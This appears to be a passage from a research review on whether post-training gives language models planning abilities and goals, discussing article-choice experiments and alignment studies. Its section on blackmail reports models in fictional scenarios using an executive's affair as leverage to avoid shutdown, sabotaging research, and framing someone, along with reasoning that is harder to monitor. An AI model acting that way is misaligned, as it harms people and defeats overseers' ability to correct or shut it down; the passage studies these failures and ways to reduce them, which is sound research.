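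*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) treats a pretrained model as a fixed set of circuits and assumes that post-training only improves the choice of circuit for each request. If this were right, any planning in an assistant would use circuits learned in next-token training. But this is a simplifying assumption that makes the paper's mathematics possible, not a finding about what long reinforcement learning can build.

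### Planning before and after post-training

Some planning experiments include base models. Hanna and Ameisen tested the base versions of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the choice between "a" and "an". The base models recalled "a" about as well as the tuned versions, and those with at least 1.7 billion parameters recalled "an" more often. Next-token training is therefore enough for a model to choose the less common article, and post-training seems to have made the models slightly worse at it.

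The result was the opposite for "is" and "are". Both versions did well on "are", but only the tuned models eventually did well on "is". Like the small tuned models, the base models could do the arithmetic but failed to choose the verb that matched the number. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the training data explains the difference, because the article task resembles ordinary text, while instruction tuning concentrates on maths. If so, post-training helps with whatever the model practises during it, and has no general effect on planning.

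This comparison covers only how often the models chose the right word, so it doesn't show whether the base models represented the noun first.

Nainani and colleagues examined the internals of the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B. They expected post-training to strengthen planning but concluded that it mostly improves how the model chooses between plans. The tetrahedral number task fits this conclusion well.

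Another of their tasks, writing a function that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number, fits less well. The tuned model wrote "digits" first because it was about to sort them, and a feature pointing to "sort" was active just before. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with "max_num" instead and the program failed. The base model aimed for "max" from the start and never sorted the digits. Nainani and colleagues found no sign that it also represented the correct beginning, so tuning had done more here than strengthen one existing plan over another. The base model may still have been able to sort in other contexts.

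The researchers' comparison may also have left out features that appeared only after tuning, because they identified features in both versions using auxiliary networks that others had trained on the base model.

Maar and colleagues found that tuned models scored higher than their base versions on planning rhymes, and they suggest that typical post-training may boost planning. Steering also had a stronger effect in tuned models on questions that either of two nouns could answer. But the models that rhymed best also scored best on every measure of planning. A base model might continue a first line as free verse, while a tuned model is more likely to treat it as a request for a couplet. Tuned models may therefore score higher because they try to rhyme more often, not because they plan better when they do.

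Together, these comparisons show that some planning-like behaviour exists before post-training. They don't show how much reinforcement learning adds, because none of them separates it from the rest of post-training.

### Does a model learn to plan from its own mistakes?

Hanna and Ameisen think planning is hard for a network to learn. The network has to represent the later word and work out which earlier words would fit it, and it needs different mechanisms for articles and rhymes. A network may therefore learn to plan only once simpler methods stop lowering its loss.

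They also suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan, much as in the path-star task. Suppose a model gives "an" a probability of only 0.2 after the description of an accountant. The loss on that token is 1.61, which adds only 0.08 to the average loss over a text of 20 tokens. The model then predicts "accountant" from the true text, which already contains "an", so its earlier error doesn't affect this prediction.

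If the model writes the text itself, it will usually write "a" and have to continue from there. A grader that accepts only the right profession with the right article would give it no reward in at least 80% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen conjecture that models trained on their own output in this way may face more pressure to plan.

The argument is plausible for words that decide whether the whole text succeeds, but reinforcement learning gives less specific feedback. Next-token training provides the right token at every position, whereas a 1,000-token letter gets a single grade that doesn't show which token was at fault. With many graders, the article wouldn't affect the grade.

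*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) tries to explain mathematically why reinforcement learning does better on planning tasks than supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on worked examples. One of the methods it studies, Q-learning, learns a value for each possible next step. These values become biased when the only reward is for the final outcome, and adding rewards for intermediate steps removes the bias. So learning from outcomes alone doesn't guarantee that early steps are valued correctly.

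This analysis is about how well models learn to solve planning tasks, and it does not show whether they represent a later word and work back from it. Hanna and Ameisen did not test their conjecture, and neither did the other experiments described here.

Recent commercial models do more reasoning that they don't write down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. More reinforcement learning could be one cause, but successive models can also differ in size, data and architecture. Solving a problem without writing out the reasoning also doesn't require planning later words.

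### Where did the blackmail come from?

There is even less direct evidence about preferences and goals. The clearest comparison is the coin flip described earlier, where a post-trained Claude model predicted that the coin would favour the task it preferred, while its base version usually treated the coin as fair. That suggests post-training created or greatly strengthened the preference. Research on blackmail, by contrast, suggests that an aim came from next-token training.

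In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios like the email-assistant test described earlier. In one transcript, the model wrote that being shut down would stop it from serving the goal in its instructions, so it should use an executive's affair as leverage. The model reasoned from an outcome to an action, but it did so in written text, and the prompt supplied the goal.

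In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behaviour in Claude 4. Training meant to make the model behave well might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or the behaviour might have been an unwanted carry-over from training on other tasks. Or safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, might not have taught the model how to behave as an agent, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the third explanation is largely correct. On their account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI often go.

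As evidence, the researchers report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one scenario when the AI had a randomly chosen name other than Claude, as we would expect if safety training had mainly shaped one character. They also gave a base model further next-token training on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs, then trained it on ordinary chats. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them.

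The stories show that text about AI characters can change what a model does in these scenarios, but not that such text caused the original behaviour, because a new influence can counteract a tendency that came from somewhere else.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that misbehaviour in small models fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model with no special training beforehand. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning didn't cause the misbehaviour. But these runs used only tasks designed to make the model less harmful. Rewarding the model for completing long programming tasks by any means might have had a different effect.

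If their explanation is right, next-token training can give a model something that works like a goal without rewarding any outcome. A model that has read many stories about machines fighting to survive can predict what such a machine would do next. If the model is writing as that machine and has access to an email account, predicting that the machine would send an email can result in the model sending one.

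### How widely do trained-in aims apply?

If post-training gives a model a general aim, the effects should appear in situations unlike the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by comparing several sets of training data. They measured how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

Training on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, all showing an AI that declined to misbehave, reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this data reduced it to about 1%.

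A very different set of examples, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well with only 3 million tokens. The largest of the other sets had about 85 million. In the advice examples, the AI had no dilemma of its own and took no action, so whatever the model learned had carried over from advising a person to acting as an agent.

The quality of the advice in the examples mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. When the model was trained on the first drafts instead, it misbehaved 19% of the time.

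Training on examples that resembled the tests did not improve the model's results in separate audits of a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn to behave well in situations that resemble its training without behaving well in others.

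In another experiment, next-token training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which reduced misbehaviour further.

The researchers produced most of these changes with next-token training on chosen text, because they found it quicker to experiment with than reinforcement learning. They say that using the same prompts in reinforcement learning had similar effects. At least for this behaviour, the content of the training seems to have mattered more than whether it used a reward or a next-token loss.

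Reinforcement learning also carried over better to the agent scenarios when its tasks were more varied. The researchers made the instructions in chat tasks involving harmful requests more varied and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the request. The model's behaviour in the agent scenarios then improved faster, by a small but significant amount.

Even the better methods didn't produce one consistent set of values. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. A model can apparently learn facts about a character's values without fully adopting them as its own.

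Lindsey is less optimistic about alignment training in general. He writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The failed transfer from test-like examples is consistent with this, but the advice examples show that broader effects are possible.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents design post-training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, public benchmarks already measured all ten problems, and reducing a well-defined fault is probably easier than giving a model an aim that governs everything it does.

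None of this shows that the training created a goal, meaning an outcome the model works towards. A model that has learned not to blackmail people may be following a rule at each step, even if that rule covers many situations.

### The missing experiment

To separate the effects of the two kinds of training, researchers could train several copies of one base model on the same task, each in a different way. For Hanna and Ameisen's conjecture, the task could be to complete descriptions of professions, with a grader that accepts only the right noun after the right article.

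| Copy | Text it learns from | How training uses the text |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Correct answers written by people | Next-token loss |
| Selected text | Correct answers the base model wrote before this training | Next-token loss |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers the model writes as it learns | Reward for right answers, with wrong ones counting against it |

The second copy is important because it learns from a model's own text, but with teacher forcing and without the failures. If it planned as much as the third copy, learning from current mistakes would not be the important factor. If the third copy planned more, that would support the conjecture.

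Accuracy alone would not show that a copy plans, so the researchers would train each copy to the same recall of "an", then suppress the noun features and measure how far the probability of "an" fell. They could test whether the ability carried over by repeating this with "is" and "are", which the copies' training had not targeted. Running the same tests on checkpoints saved during pretraining would show when the mechanism first appeared. A fully open model such as Olmo 3 would suit this experiment.

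A similar comparison could test for goals. The researchers would train the copies on letters about faulty kettles, with a working kettle as the rewarded outcome. Halfway through a new correspondence, they would tell each copy that a friend had given the customer a kettle. If the copy trained by reinforcement learning stopped asking for one and the others continued, it would have learned something about the outcome from the reward that the others had not learned from the selected letters. If it also continued, it would have learned only how to complain more successfully.

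The researchers would also have each copy write the shop's replies and predict a coin flip that decided whether the customer got a kettle. If both the replies and the predictions were biased towards the kettle, and only after reinforcement learning, that would be good evidence that the reward had produced a preference extending beyond the customer's character.
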